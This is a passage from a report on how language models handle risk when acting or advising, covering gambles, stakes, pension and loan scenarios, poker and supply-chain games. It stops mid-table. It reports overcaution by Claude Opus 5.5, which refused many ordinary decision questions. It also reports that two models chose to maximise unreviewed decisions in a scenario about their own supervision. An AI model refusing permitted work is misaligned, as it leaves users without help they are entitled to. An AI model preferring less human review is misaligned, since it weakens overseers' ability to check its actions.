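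To find out why the two groups differ, the researchers compared open-weight models that come in both an ordinary version and one trained for mathematical reasoning. In the Qwen and Olmo families, the version trained for mathematical reasoning was consistently in the reasoning group, and the ordinary version was in the conversational group. This is good evidence that the training matters, although the two versions can differ in other ways too.

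The training seems to have changed how firmly the models chose more than it changed their risk preference. When Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the answers about stated odds, estimated risk preference was 0.84 for one small Qwen model and 0.85 for its mathematical counterpart, where 1 is neutral. Estimated decisiveness on gains rose from 57 to the maximum of 1,000. The researchers warn against reading such estimates closely, but the pattern suggests that a conversational model's erratic choices are a separate problem from caution.

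The effect of reasoning training may not be permanent. The small conversational Olmo model started from an early version of the reasoning model but still ended up in the conversational group.

### The move towards risk neutrality

Mikaelson and colleagues followed the change over a longer period with fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. They used the gamble on 20 tokens or nothing, where a certainty equivalent of 9.5 counts as risk-neutral. Among the full-size models, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, GPT-5.1 reached 9.29, and GPT-5.6 was almost exactly neutral at 9.49.

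Suppose a company's agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 8 and this gamble. It would usually take the sure amount with GPT-4.1 and gamble with GPT-5.1. The company could therefore reverse its policy by updating the model, even if it left the agent's instructions unchanged.

The smaller models moved toward risk neutrality less steadily. The certainty equivalent of the smallest size fell from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4, and the middle size was briefly risk-seeking, with a certainty equivalent of 10.02. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk-neutral.

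The researchers then tested four current models on 68 versions of the question. Some versions changed the layout or tone, for instance to legal language or the style of a detective novel. Others added a sentence, such as "My financial advisor will review your answer" or "It is a Tuesday." The researchers also varied the order of the options, the format of the answer, and whether the model saw all eleven sure amounts together or one at a time. In the reported results, the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 always moved by less than 0.2 tokens.

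Claude Opus 5 was the exception. Its certainty equivalent varied by about 0.9 tokens with the wording, even after the researchers excluded the most extreme fifth of the versions. It also varied by 0.95 with the order of the options and by 1.46 depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together. These figures measure spread, so Opus 5's higher numbers mean that it is less stable than the other models, although Mikaelson and colleagues write at one point that it is "substantially more stable".

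GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, is another exception to the trend. It is more cautious than its predecessor on plain gambles for money, and valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at only about $65. It was risk-neutral when it played the token game for itself, so a buyer who had tested it only with tokens would have been misled about how it treats gambles for money.

### Raising the stakes

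The same study raised the stakes from a gamble worth $10 on average to one worth $10 million. Each gamble was equally likely to pay 50% or 150% of its expected value, so the risk premium could not sensibly exceed 50%.

| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
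| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | About 8% |

Two smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout.

Mikaelson and colleagues count this as inconsistency, though they accept that some sensitivity to stakes may be desirable. A person with one fixed attitude to risk would show it too. An owner with $1 million and a risk aversion of 4 should pay almost nothing to avoid the risk in the $10 gamble. The right premium for this owner is about 4.5% when the gamble is worth $100,000 and about 36% when it is worth $10 million. The four frontier models correctly become more cautious as the stakes rise, but most are too cautious at the smallest stakes and all are too bold at the largest.

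A company with $10 billion and the same risk aversion should give up only about $5,000 to avoid the risk in the largest gamble, but Claude Sonnet 5 would give up $2.4 million. The models had no information about anyone's wealth, so their answers could not have suited both principals. A trial with small sums would not have revealed the problem, because Sonnet would give up just a dollar to avoid the risk in a $10 gamble.

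### Choosing for somebody else

In another version of the token game, the model chose for itself, for a person or for another AI system. When choosing for a person, it had to estimate what that person would prefer. Five of the nine models tested became more cautious for a person than for themselves:

| Model | Certainty equivalent for itself | For a person |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
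| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B showed no meaningful difference.

The extra caution may be a reasonable guess at what people want, since most are risk-averse. Offered a sure 8 instead of the gamble, Kimi K3 would usually gamble for itself but take the 8 more often than not for a person. The same caution would be expensive for a company that makes many such choices, as in the earlier example of 1,000 gambles. None of these versions named a company as the beneficiary, so the results don't show whether "choose for our firm" would make the model as cautious as "choose for this person".

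Making the tokens worth something usually increased caution further. When each token was worth $10 to the person, Gemini 3.8 Flash's certainty equivalent fell by another 0.67, while Kimi K3's rose by 0.39. The researchers also tried other rewards, such as extra computing power for the model. Of the 20 shifts too large to be noise, 18 were towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any of the rewards.

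### The pension fund

Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote thirteen scenarios that were more realistic, on topics such as crops, transport and an AI system's own resources. Most current models treated nearly all of them as plain gambles. The main exception was a scenario about a schoolteachers' pension fund, in which even GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash became strongly risk-averse.

The fund's manager must choose between two investments for the next ten years. One has a known return, which varies from question to question. The other returns either 12% or 2% a year for the whole decade, with equal probability, and so averages 7%. In one published answer, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a guaranteed 5.5% on the grounds that a decade at 2% would endanger the teachers' pensions.

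Suppose the fund starts with $100 million. The safe investment grows to $171 million at 5.5% a year. The risky one grows to either $311 million or $122 million, an average of $216 million. If the fund will owe $165 million, the safe investment covers it and the risky one has a 50% chance of falling $43 million short. If the fund will owe $190 million, the safe investment will fall short, and only the risky one can pay the pensions in full. The scenario omits the most important number, how much the fund will owe, so the models had to supply it.

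Asked the same question, with a safe return of 5%, Claude Opus 5 chose the safe investment in one published answer and the risky one in another. In both, it calculated that the risky investment was worth about 6.9% a year to an investor with logarithmic utility. When it chose the safe investment, it argued that a pension fund should be more cautious than such an investor. When it chose the risky one, it argued that the investment would be worth about 5.9% a year even to someone with a risk aversion of 10.

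That second figure is wrong for this scenario because it applies to a one-year bet. For a bet that fixes the return for a decade, the correct figure is about 2.8%. For someone with a risk aversion of 4, it is about 4.2%, so the safe 5% is the better choice. A manager who approved the risky investment because the explanation included a calculation would have relied on the explanation's weakest part.

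Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen scenarios. In one, an AI system chooses between two sets of rules for its own supervision. The first lets it make a fixed number of decisions without human review, and the second might allow many more or slightly fewer. Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14 unreviewed decisions in every 100 instead of a gamble that averaged 45. Its explanation was that it had no reason to maximise its own independence. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble's average of 45 was higher. Their arithmetic was correct, but their choices treated less supervision as better.

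Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, often refused to answer, whereas Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had refused none of roughly 36,000 questions between them. Opus 5.5 refused 69% of the time in the token game when choosing for a person, 33% of the time in the realistic scenarios about human affairs, and up to a third of the time in some sets of gambles with no story. In the scenario about supervision, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did, so the wording seems to matter more than the decision. Refusals also have consequences for a business, because an agent that declines to choose a supplier can leave it without stock.

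### Calculating the expected value and acting on it

One possible explanation for the trend is that older models couldn't do the arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by examining 13,538 answers in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. Two other models classified the written reasons without being shown which model had produced them. Most of the models gave an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, but GPT-4o did in only about half. Arithmetic mistakes accounted for at most 5% of these choices for any model outside the GLM family, and up to 11% within it.

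Older models more often calculated the expected value but then chose differently because of the scenario. Newer models tend to decide from the calculation alone. Among answers that followed the expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The researchers point out that written reasons don't always reveal what caused a choice, but the models' choices fit this explanation. An expected-value calculation gives the same result in legal language as in plain English, so a model that relies on it will be risk-neutral and consistent across wordings.

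A model can choose consistently by following one rule, even if that rule isn't to maximize expected value. Some additional scenarios stated a fixed consequence, such as regulators seizing a bank if its result fell below a limit. Models often avoided the gamble in these scenarios, and rewording hardly changed their choices. Rewording changed their choices much more when a low result was just a smaller number and they had to judge how bad it was.

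Risk neutrality works well for routine purchasing, where a company makes many small, independent choices and irrelevant details shouldn't affect them. It also makes the agent easier to check, because anyone with the same figures can repeat the calculation. It is dangerous when a loss could end the business.

A model can also base its calculation on the wrong quantity. Suppose a clinic has four patients who each need one dose of a medicine. One supplier will certainly deliver four doses, and another has an equal chance of delivering ten or none. The second delivers five doses on average, so a model that maximises expected doses will choose it. But the clinic can use only four doses, so it would treat an average of two patients with the second supplier and all four with the first. A risk-neutral agent that counted patients instead of doses would choose the first supplier. Mikaelson and colleagues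 found that several current models use the numbers in the question without considering whether extra units are worth less.

### Why another study found only risk-averse models

These results seem to conflict with those of Buchanan and Foster, who a few months earlier found that all twelve of their models were risk-averse. The most likely explanation is that the studies differed in how the models had to answer, what the question was about and how old the models were. This is an inference, because neither study put both kinds of question to the same range of current models.

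Buchanan and Foster measured the first letter of the answer, so the models couldn't write out any calculations first. Early OpenAI models were also more cautious in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests when they had to answer without explaining. But the lack of written calculation can't fully explain the caution, because Buchanan and Foster's questions included the expected return of each investment, and a risk-neutral model only had to pick the larger number. Small models also didn't become consistently less risk-averse when they could explain themselves first, and GPT-5.6's average of 9.49 includes questions that it had to answer without giving reasons.

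The wording probably matters too. Every question was about an "annual financial portfolio" and gave a standard deviation, which is how investment textbooks introduce the trade-off between risk and return. The pension fund was the only realistic scenario that changed the answers of several otherwise neutral models. Some caution about investments may be sound, since a β of 0.005, close to the middle of the twelve estimates, corresponds to the logarithmic utility behind Kelly's rule.

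Two models appeared in both studies. GPT-4o was risk-averse in each, even when it could explain its answers, which suggests that the model's age is the reason. Qwen3 8B was risk-averse about portfolios but neutral in the token game. It was also close to neutral in the test of stakes, where the question included the expected value and asked for reasoning. But on some plain gambles for dollars, it took every sure amount offered, however small. When a model's answers vary this much, a single measurement reflects the question more than the model.

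### A test plan

A company should therefore test the model on the company's own decisions. The shop could begin with its weekly order of 225 units, which has an expected profit of 1,017. Suppose a caterer offers to buy the whole delivery at a fixed price. The tester varies the offer so that the shop's guaranteed profit ranges from 800 to 1,200 in steps of 50, and records the lowest profit the agent accepts. The owner answers the same questions before seeing the agent's answers. If the owner would accept 900 but the agent accepts nothing below 1,050, the agent takes more risk than the owner wants.

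The test should match the job in these respects:

1. **Stakes:** include a routine order, the largest order the agent may place alone, and something in between. State the company's reserves if the agent will know them at work.
2. **Wording:** use the real instructions, and show past sales as records if the agent will see records. Ask for reasons only if the agent will normally give them.
3. **Beneficiary:** name the company, client or customer who will bear the result.
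4. **Variations:** swap the order of the options and describe the same outcomes once as gains and once as losses. The agent's choices should stay the same.
5. **Refusals:** count them separately, because leaving them out can make an unreliable agent look consistent.

The full list has nine offers, so 50 repetitions of each take 450 answers. Testing a model that switches sharply takes far fewer. The tester can start with the middle offer, see which option the model chooses, and halve the remaining range each time. Four rounds of 20 answers, half in each order, are enough to find the switching point. This shortcut doesn't suit models that switch gradually, as Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did in several of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios.

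The company should save the questions and repeat them whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. Developers often offer a model under a general name that can later point to a newer version, so the company also needs to know when the model has changed. Its software can record the exact version that answers each time, as Chandramouli and Gernand did when they requested three OpenAI models by their general names.

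Before seeing the new results, the owner should decide how large a change in money is acceptable. If the shop's agent used to accept a sure profit of 900 and now requires 1,000, the owner might tolerate that for a weekly milk order but not for a year's supply. If the developer still offers the old version, the shop can keep using it until the new one passes.

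## When the model advises and a person decides

These tests matter even if a company's model only gives advice, as agents do at most UK financial firms that use them. A manager can overrule advice that is too cautious or too bold, but often decides using options, descriptions and forecasts that the model supplied, so the model's attitude to risk can still shape the decision.

### A shortlist of two

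Suppose a manager gives a model three project proposals and asks for a shortlist of two. The figures are invented:

| Project | Possible results | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| A | $40,000 for certain | $40,000 |
| B | 70% chance of earning $100,000, 30% chance of losing $20,000 | $64,000 |
| C | 40% chance of earning $400,000, 60% chance of losing $100,000 | $100,000 |

The model leaves out C because it will probably lose money, and the manager picks B. The company gives up $36,000 of expected profit ($100,000 − $64,000). The manager may even think B is the bold choice, since it is the riskier of the two on the list. The company's records will show that a person compared the options and decided.

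Whether the model was wrong to drop C depends on how much money the company has. For an owner with $10 million and a risk aversion of 4, C has a certainty equivalent of about $88,000 and B about $63,000, so the shortlist cost this owner about $25,000 after allowing for risk. For an owner with only $1 million, C is worth about $11,000 and B about $58,000, so dropping C did no harm. Without information about the company's reserves, the model can't distinguish these cases, and a manager who never sees C can't correct a mistaken shortlist.

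A model can also list all three projects and still steer the choice, either by recommending B or by how it describes C. It could describe C as having "a 60% chance of losing $100,000" or as "risking 1% of our capital for a 40% chance of $400,000". Both descriptions are true for the larger company, but the person deciding may respond to them differently.

The manager's choice also depends on the model's forecast. C has a higher expected profit than B only if its chance of success is above 32.8%. If the model estimates 30% instead of 40%, even a risk-neutral manager who does the arithmetic correctly will choose B. Safety training may be one reason for cautious forecasts, but a manager who sees only the number can't tell whether it is low because of caution or because of the evidence.

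Managers may also ask a model how much risk their customers would accept. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared people's choices in a series of lottery games with the choices two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, made when simulating those people. Both models were more risk-averse than the people, although o1-mini came closer. These models are old, but a company that relies on such predictions should still check them against its customers' actual choices.

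### How far people follow the advice

Before language models, researchers had found that people sometimes trusted algorithms too little and sometimes favoured their advice over a person's. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion", in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use its forecasts, even when these were better than a person's. The same researchers reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described the opposite, "algorithm appreciation". Their participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The results may differ partly because these participants hadn't first watched the algorithm fail.

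People who ask a chatbot for financial advice usually haven't seen its past mistakes and are free to adjust its suggestions, so the older results would predict that they follow it to some extent. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*. They gave two OpenAI models the same table of eleven pension products. GPT-4 Turbo recommended an aggressive portfolio, with half the money in two of the high-risk products, while GPT-4o recommended a conservative one, with 40% in the two safest.

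The researchers then asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among the products. Each participant saw one of the two recommendations, chosen at random, and could revise their portfolio. Their small bonus depended on how the final portfolio performed in a simulation, so both its return and its risk affected their pay.

The researchers scored each final portfolio on a scale from 0 (the conservative recommendation) to 1 (the aggressive one). People who saw the aggressive advice scored 0.37 higher on average than those who saw the conservative advice, so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into their portfolios. Their expected return was 1.2 percentage points a year higher and their standard deviation 2.1 points higher, with no detectable difference in return per unit of risk. Over 20 years, the higher return would produce about a quarter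 more money on average, with a wider range of possible results. An employer that moves its pension adviser to a newer model could therefore change how much risk its staff take with their retirement savings, even if it didn't intend to.

About 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and those who did went roughly halfway towards the advice. People tend to treat advice from other people the same way, moving towards it but giving too much weight to their own first answer. In this experiment, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio had a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who were wrong about this closed about 14% of the gap between their portfolio and the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios just as much, but less of the change was towards the advice. However,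 the researchers asked about these beliefs afterwards, so some participants may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

Unlike a saver, who can follow a recommendation partway, a company usually has to accept or reject Project C as a whole. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested an either-or choice between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's and disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken its influence.

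Suppose a recommendation moved 30 out of every 100 managers from Project C to Project B. That would cost an average of 0.3 × $36,000 = $10,800 per decision. If all the managers would otherwise have chosen C, leaving it off the list would cost the full $36,000 per decision, because managers can resist a recommendation but can't choose an option they don't know about.

Advice does not always change a decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed how they split the money. The pension advice may have had more effect because fewer people have firm views on how to divide a pension among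 eleven products than on how generous they want to be.

### Advice over a lifetime

A person may ask for financial advice many times, so small differences in the answers can add up. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to at most 90 who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year. For each simulated year, they took a request from a participant of similar age, income and employment status and replaced its numbers with the simulated person's. A second model turned the written advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.

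The advice was better than what most of the respondents were doing. A third of them owned no stocks, and on average respondents held about 30% of their savings in stocks. People who followed the advice would hold about 65% on average, mostly in diversified funds, and that percentage would fall with age after about 45. Nearly all would have more than $10,000 saved by age 30, while over a fifth of respondents in every age group had less.

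The researchers also estimated what level of risk aversion would lead a rational lifetime planner to make similar choices. The best fit was 5.3, and they got almost the same figure with Gemini 3 Flash (5.1) and GPT-5.6 Terra (5.3). Under the formula for the $1 million portfolio, someone with a risk aversion of 5.3 would put only 29% in the risky fund. The difference arises partly because the formula leaves out future wages, which for many workers are like a large and fairly safe investment. Holding 65% in shares can therefore be cautious for a 30-year-old with a secure job but bold for a pensioner.

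Following the advice could also change how much risk a household takes without anyone deciding to change it. GPT-5.2's advice tended to cover where to put new savings but not whether to rebalance existing ones. If a household has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by half, the proportion of its savings in shares grows from 60% to 69%. Unless somebody suggests selling some shares, the household will keep taking the extra risk.

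GPT-5.2 also recommended less risk to women. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman". In a single year, the female label lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.54 percentage points. Differences in what women and men had written lowered it by another 0.96 points. In a separate simulation, people whose advice came only from women's requests had about $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60 than those whose advice came from men's. A woman reading her own advice would have no reason to notice the difference, because she wouldn't see what a man would have been told.

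The simulation shows what would happen if people followed the advice exactly, which the Korean participants did not. It also assumes that the advice suits the person who asked for it. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested whether models consider a client's whole situation. Ross and Lo invented 1,000 clients whose details varied almost independently of each other, and had four OpenAI models build each client a portfolio from 20 products. They then fitted simpler statistical models to predict the portfolios from the clients' details.

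For most models, the client's own description of their risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and investment timeline mattered much less, and income hardly at all. Only GPT-5.4 used the information more evenly. A client who calls himself aggressive but needs the money for a house in two years might therefore get much the same portfolio as an aggressive client saving for retirement, even if the model's explanation mentions the house. Ross and Lo point out that each recommendation can look sensible by itself, so checking a few answers is unlikely to reveal the problem.

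### What the person can correct

Eisfeldt and Schubert (2024), in *AI and Finance*, described which of a loan officer's tasks a language model could speed up. The model could calculate payment schedules by itself and, with extra software, help analyse an applicant's finances. At the time, it could not approve the loan because that required a final decision. Their classification was about saving time, but it also describes a natural way to divide the work, in which the model analyses and the officer approves.

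Suppose a loan earns the bank $1,000 if the borrower repays and loses it $6,000 otherwise. The loan is worth making if the chance of default is below 1,000 / 7,000 = 14.3%. An applicant with a 12% chance of default would earn the bank $160 on average. But if the model estimates 16%, the loan officer calculates an average loss of $120 and turns the applicant down, so the model's forecast has determined the decision even though the officer has the final say.

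An officer can correct the estimate when they have information the model lacks, for instance that the applicant has just won a large contract. The shop manager who knew about the roadworks was in the same position. The officer can also reject a loan that would break one of the bank's limits, or ask about a figure that looks odd.

It is much harder to notice that the model is a little too cautious about everybody. The bank will eventually see more defaults than it expected if the model underestimates the risk of default, but if the model overestimates it, the bank will turn down good borrowers and never find out that they would have repaid. The loans it does make will perform better than forecast, which looks like success. Likewise, a company that never starts Project C won't learn what it would have earned. Human approval is therefore more likely to expose a model that is too bold than one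 that is too cautious.

Information can also disappear before it reaches the model or the officer. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies loan applications that borrowers write with the help of generative AI. The writing improves but becomes more alike, so lenders learn less about each borrower from it, and their return on investment falls by about 15%. An officer can't recover the lost information by reading each application carefully.

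### Getting better advice

The manager with three projects could ask the model to list all three, including any it would reject, with the probability and size of each possible result. The manager would ask for a recommendation only after reading the list. Ordinary software can check that no project is missing. This is harder when the model searches for the options itself, as it might with suppliers. The manager can ask which suppliers the model rejected and why, but cannot ask about any it failed to find.

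None of these studies tested that procedure as a whole, but there is evidence for asking for probabilities separately from recommendations. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models images unrelated to the payoffs, then had them choose between a safe asset and a risky one. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points. When asked separately for the probability that the risky asset was good, the models gave nearly the same answers whatever the image, all close to the correct values. A manager who asked for the probability could therefore have worked out the better choice, even if the image had influenced the model's recommendation.

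Asking for reasons seems to help less. In half of Choi and colleagues' experiment, the recommendation came with a short explanation. About 41% of the difference in advice carried over into people's final portfolios when they saw the explanation, and 32% when they didn't, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The experiment showed no sign that the explanation made people more critical.

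Choosing which analyses people read can improve their decisions. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested an algorithm that chose which model-written analyses to show alongside an AI's recommendation, in tasks such as predicting incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. With these analyses, people made more accurate decisions and relied on the recommendations more appropriately. These tasks had right answers, whereas the best choice between Projects B and C depends on the owner. Someone who wanted to sell Project B could also choose analyses that hide its weaknesses.

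More complete information improved GPT-5.2's household advice in some respects. Choukhmane and colleagues replaced people's own requests with a structured one that gave full details of their finances and asked for professional lifetime planning. The model then relied less on round numbers and recommended smaller spending cuts after a job loss. The implied risk aversion fell only from 5.3 to 4.7, and the model was no better at suggesting when to rebalance. Someone who wants more or less risk should therefore say so directly. In Ross and Lo's tests, web search made portfolios more diversified, but three of the four models then gave different clients more similar portfolios.

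Asking a model the same question several times shows how much its answer varies by chance. When Choukhmane and colleagues ran identical requests five times, the recommended share of savings in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. Averaging five independent answers would reduce that to 2.9 points but wouldn't remove a consistent lean towards caution. An adviser can also check whether the model neglects details by changing one fact at a time. If moving a client's house purchase from twenty years away to two barely changes the portfolio, the adviser should not rely on the model's allocation.

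A company could also have a second model check proposals before a manager sees them. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulated company boards with GPT-4o. Each board received the same proposals and the same AI-written analysis of them. Some proposals contained one fatal flaw that a careful reader could find in the text, such as inconsistent arithmetic or unlimited permission for unsafe actions. Boards whose members were told to be confident in AI approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals, and boards with a neutral attitude approved 77.0%. Boards whose members were told to be sceptical of AI, with an emphasis on verification, approved 14.9%.

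The sceptical boards approved 97.5% of the sound proposals, the same share as the trusting boards, so they were not more cautious in general. The experiment therefore tests how well the boards find errors and provides little evidence about their attitude to risk. The results suggest that a company should tell a reviewing model to verify each claim, though real directors may behave differently from GPT-4o. The trusting and neutral boards were also much more likely to approve a flawed proposal if it gave decisions to AI agents, so a model with trusting or neutral instructions would be a poor judge of whether to delegate more decisions to AI agents.

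To find out whether its model overestimates default risk, the bank would have to make some loans that the model advises against. It could approve a random sample of applicants with an estimated default risk of 16% and see how many repay. It would need about 500 of these loans to distinguish a true default rate of 16% from one of 12% with reasonable confidence. If the true rate is 16%, the loans would lose $120 each on average, for an expected total loss of $60,000. If it is 12%, they would earn about $80,000 in total, and the bank would know that it had been turning away good customers.

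## Testing models that act over many steps

A model that gives pension advice answers once and leaves the decision to the saver, but an agent that runs a shop makes hundreds of linked choices, each of which changes the money, stock and information it has for the next. A choice list may show that the agent's model is close to risk-neutral on single gambles, as most of the newest models are, but the shop's owner needs to know how the agent will behave over weeks or months. The evidence on whether a choice list predicts this is indirect, because the researchers who studied long tasks did not also give their models a choice list. Their results suggest that models that are bolder than others in one task are often bolder in other tasks too, but that many losses in long tasks have little to do with risk attitude.

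### Reported risk and action in three tasks

Sun and colleagues gave three tasks to 100 people and six models, measuring how they judged a risk separately from how they acted on it. In the first task, the model steers a drone across a grid in up to 100 moves while a wind it can't observe pushes the drone off course. It then rates the danger from 0 to 100. The researchers measured its caution by how often it corrected its course rather than pressing on. In the second, the model watches a patient's vital signs change, scores the risk and assigns one of five levels of urgency, with a heavier penalty for too little urgency than for too much. In the third, it scores the risk in a simulated market and divides a portfolio among assets of low, medium and high volatility.

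The researchers sorted the decisions into five levels, from most cautious to boldest, and fitted a curve for each model showing how its average level changed with the risk it reported. A model with a higher curve makes bolder decisions at the same reported risk.

To check consistency, they gave each model the same situations 30 times each:

| Model | Variation in reported risk | Decisions that matched the usual one at similar reported risk |
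|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3 Max | 20.2% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% |

Qwen3 Max's danger ratings for the same drone flight varied widely, but similar ratings always led to the same decision. Grok 4 was inconsistent both in its ratings and in how it acted on them, and in triage only 66% of its decisions matched the one it usually made.

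Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest model in the drone-piloting task and the most cautious in the other two. The researchers reported the agreement after excluding Grok 4, but the agreement is still unlikely to be luck. Five models would fall into the same order in three tasks by chance about once in 14,400 tries, or at most once in 2,400 if the researchers could exclude any one of the six. But a buyer can't know in advance whether its model is the exception.

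The order also doesn't show how much risk a model will take. Models became cautious at different levels of reported risk in different tasks, and the strength of their response also varied. In the drone task, the models rated the danger after flying, so a bad flight could have raised the rating. In triage, the risk score and the level of urgency are nearly the same judgement, which makes consistency easier. A company could use this kind of test to choose the more cautious of two models, but it would still need to measure how much risk the model takes on the company's own task.

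### Poker against copies and against strangers

In poker, the result also depends on other players' choices. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em. Before any shared cards appear, each player gets two private cards and chooses whether to fold, match the current bet or raise it. The study measured participation, the share of hands in which a model voluntarily put in chips at this stage, and proactiveness, the share in which it raised.

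Each model first played 30 sessions of 100 hands against five copies of itself. GPT-5.4 joined about 45% of hands and raised in 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro joined 18% to 23% and raised in 6% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell in between. When the six models then played each other, GPT-5.4 joined and raised even more often, Gemini did both even less often, and the other four showed no significant change.

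When each model played against copies of itself, it won about 17% of hands, because six identical players shared the wins. When different models played each other, GPT-5.4 won 31% of hands and Gemini won 8%. GPT-5.4 may not have made the most money, because a player who joins more hands also has more chances to lose. The published results give the average chips won in winning hands, but profit also depends on the chips lost in the other hands. Rong and colleagues did not use the results to rank the models' skill.

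Joining more hands doesn't necessarily show a taste for risk either. Suppose the pot holds 30 chips and staying in costs 10. Ignoring later bets, a risk-neutral player should stay if the chance of winning is above 10 / 40 = 25%. Of two risk-neutral models, one that estimates a 30% chance will therefore stay, and one that estimates 20% will fold. The best strategy also depends on the opponents, since raising with weak cards can be profitable when the others often fold. GPT-5.4 met several such opponents at the mixed table, so a risk-neutral player might also have become more active there. The experiment didn't collect the models' estimates of their chances of winning, so its results can't separate these explanations.

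Tests on single gambles would have revealed little of the gap. Mikaelson and colleagues tested full-size GPT models from before and after GPT-5.4, as well as a later Gemini model, and found them all nearly risk-neutral. The comparison is loose because the model versions differ, but it shows how models that look alike on a choice list could play very differently.

The researchers also increased the larger forced bet (the big blind) from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while players still started with 1,000. The share of hands Claude joined fell by nearly five percentage points with each increase. GPT-5.4 mainly raised less often, and Gemini hardly changed. Most models also joined fewer hands when only their own starting stack was cut to 500 or 100 chips.

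Folding isn't safe when the forced bets are large, even though it looks prudent. At the highest level, a player pays a fifth of its starting chips about once every six hands, whether or not it plays the hand. The player may need to take risks to survive, like the firm that had to raise 30,000 by Friday. Gemini's steadiness is just as hard to judge, because its strategy may suit all the stakes or may simply ignore them.

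### How caution travels up a supply chain

Errors can also grow as they pass from one agent to another. In the bullwhip effect, for example, small changes in what customers buy become large swings in orders further up the supply chain.

Suppose a shop sells 100 cases of beer a week and likes to hold two weeks' stock. When sales rise to 110, the shop wants 220 cases in stock instead of 200, so it orders 110 to replace what it sold and 20 to build up its stock, or 130 in total. If its suppliers all follow the same rule, the wholesaler sees orders rise by 30 and orders 130 + 60 = 190. The distributor then orders 370, and the brewery makes 910, about nine times its original output, after a 10% rise in the shop's sales.

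If sales stay at 110, the shop orders only 110 the next week. The wholesaler treats this as a fall in demand and cuts its order to 70. The distributor follows the same rule, finds it has far too much stock, and orders nothing. Each business's assumption that the latest order will be repeated is enough to cause these swings, even if none of them has a taste for risk.

Researchers use the beer game to study how models act over many steps. Four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and only the shop sees customer demand. Deliveries take weeks, and players often forget what is already on its way. A wholesaler that needs 100 more cases may order 100 this week, then another 100 next week because the first have not arrived. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) notes that both people and language models make this mistake. The mistake is a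 wrong belief about future stock, although to an observer it may look like extreme caution about running out.

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, tested the effect of telling models which attitude to take. Their agents ordered for 24 rounds, with customers buying up to eight units in each. It cost 0.5 to hold a unit for a round and 1 to keep a customer waiting for one. In a second version, each agent could also see its supplier's stock, backlog and delivery times. The table shows how many times larger the variance of the manufacturer's orders was than that of customer demand:

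| Instruction | Without shared information | With shared information |
|---|---|---|
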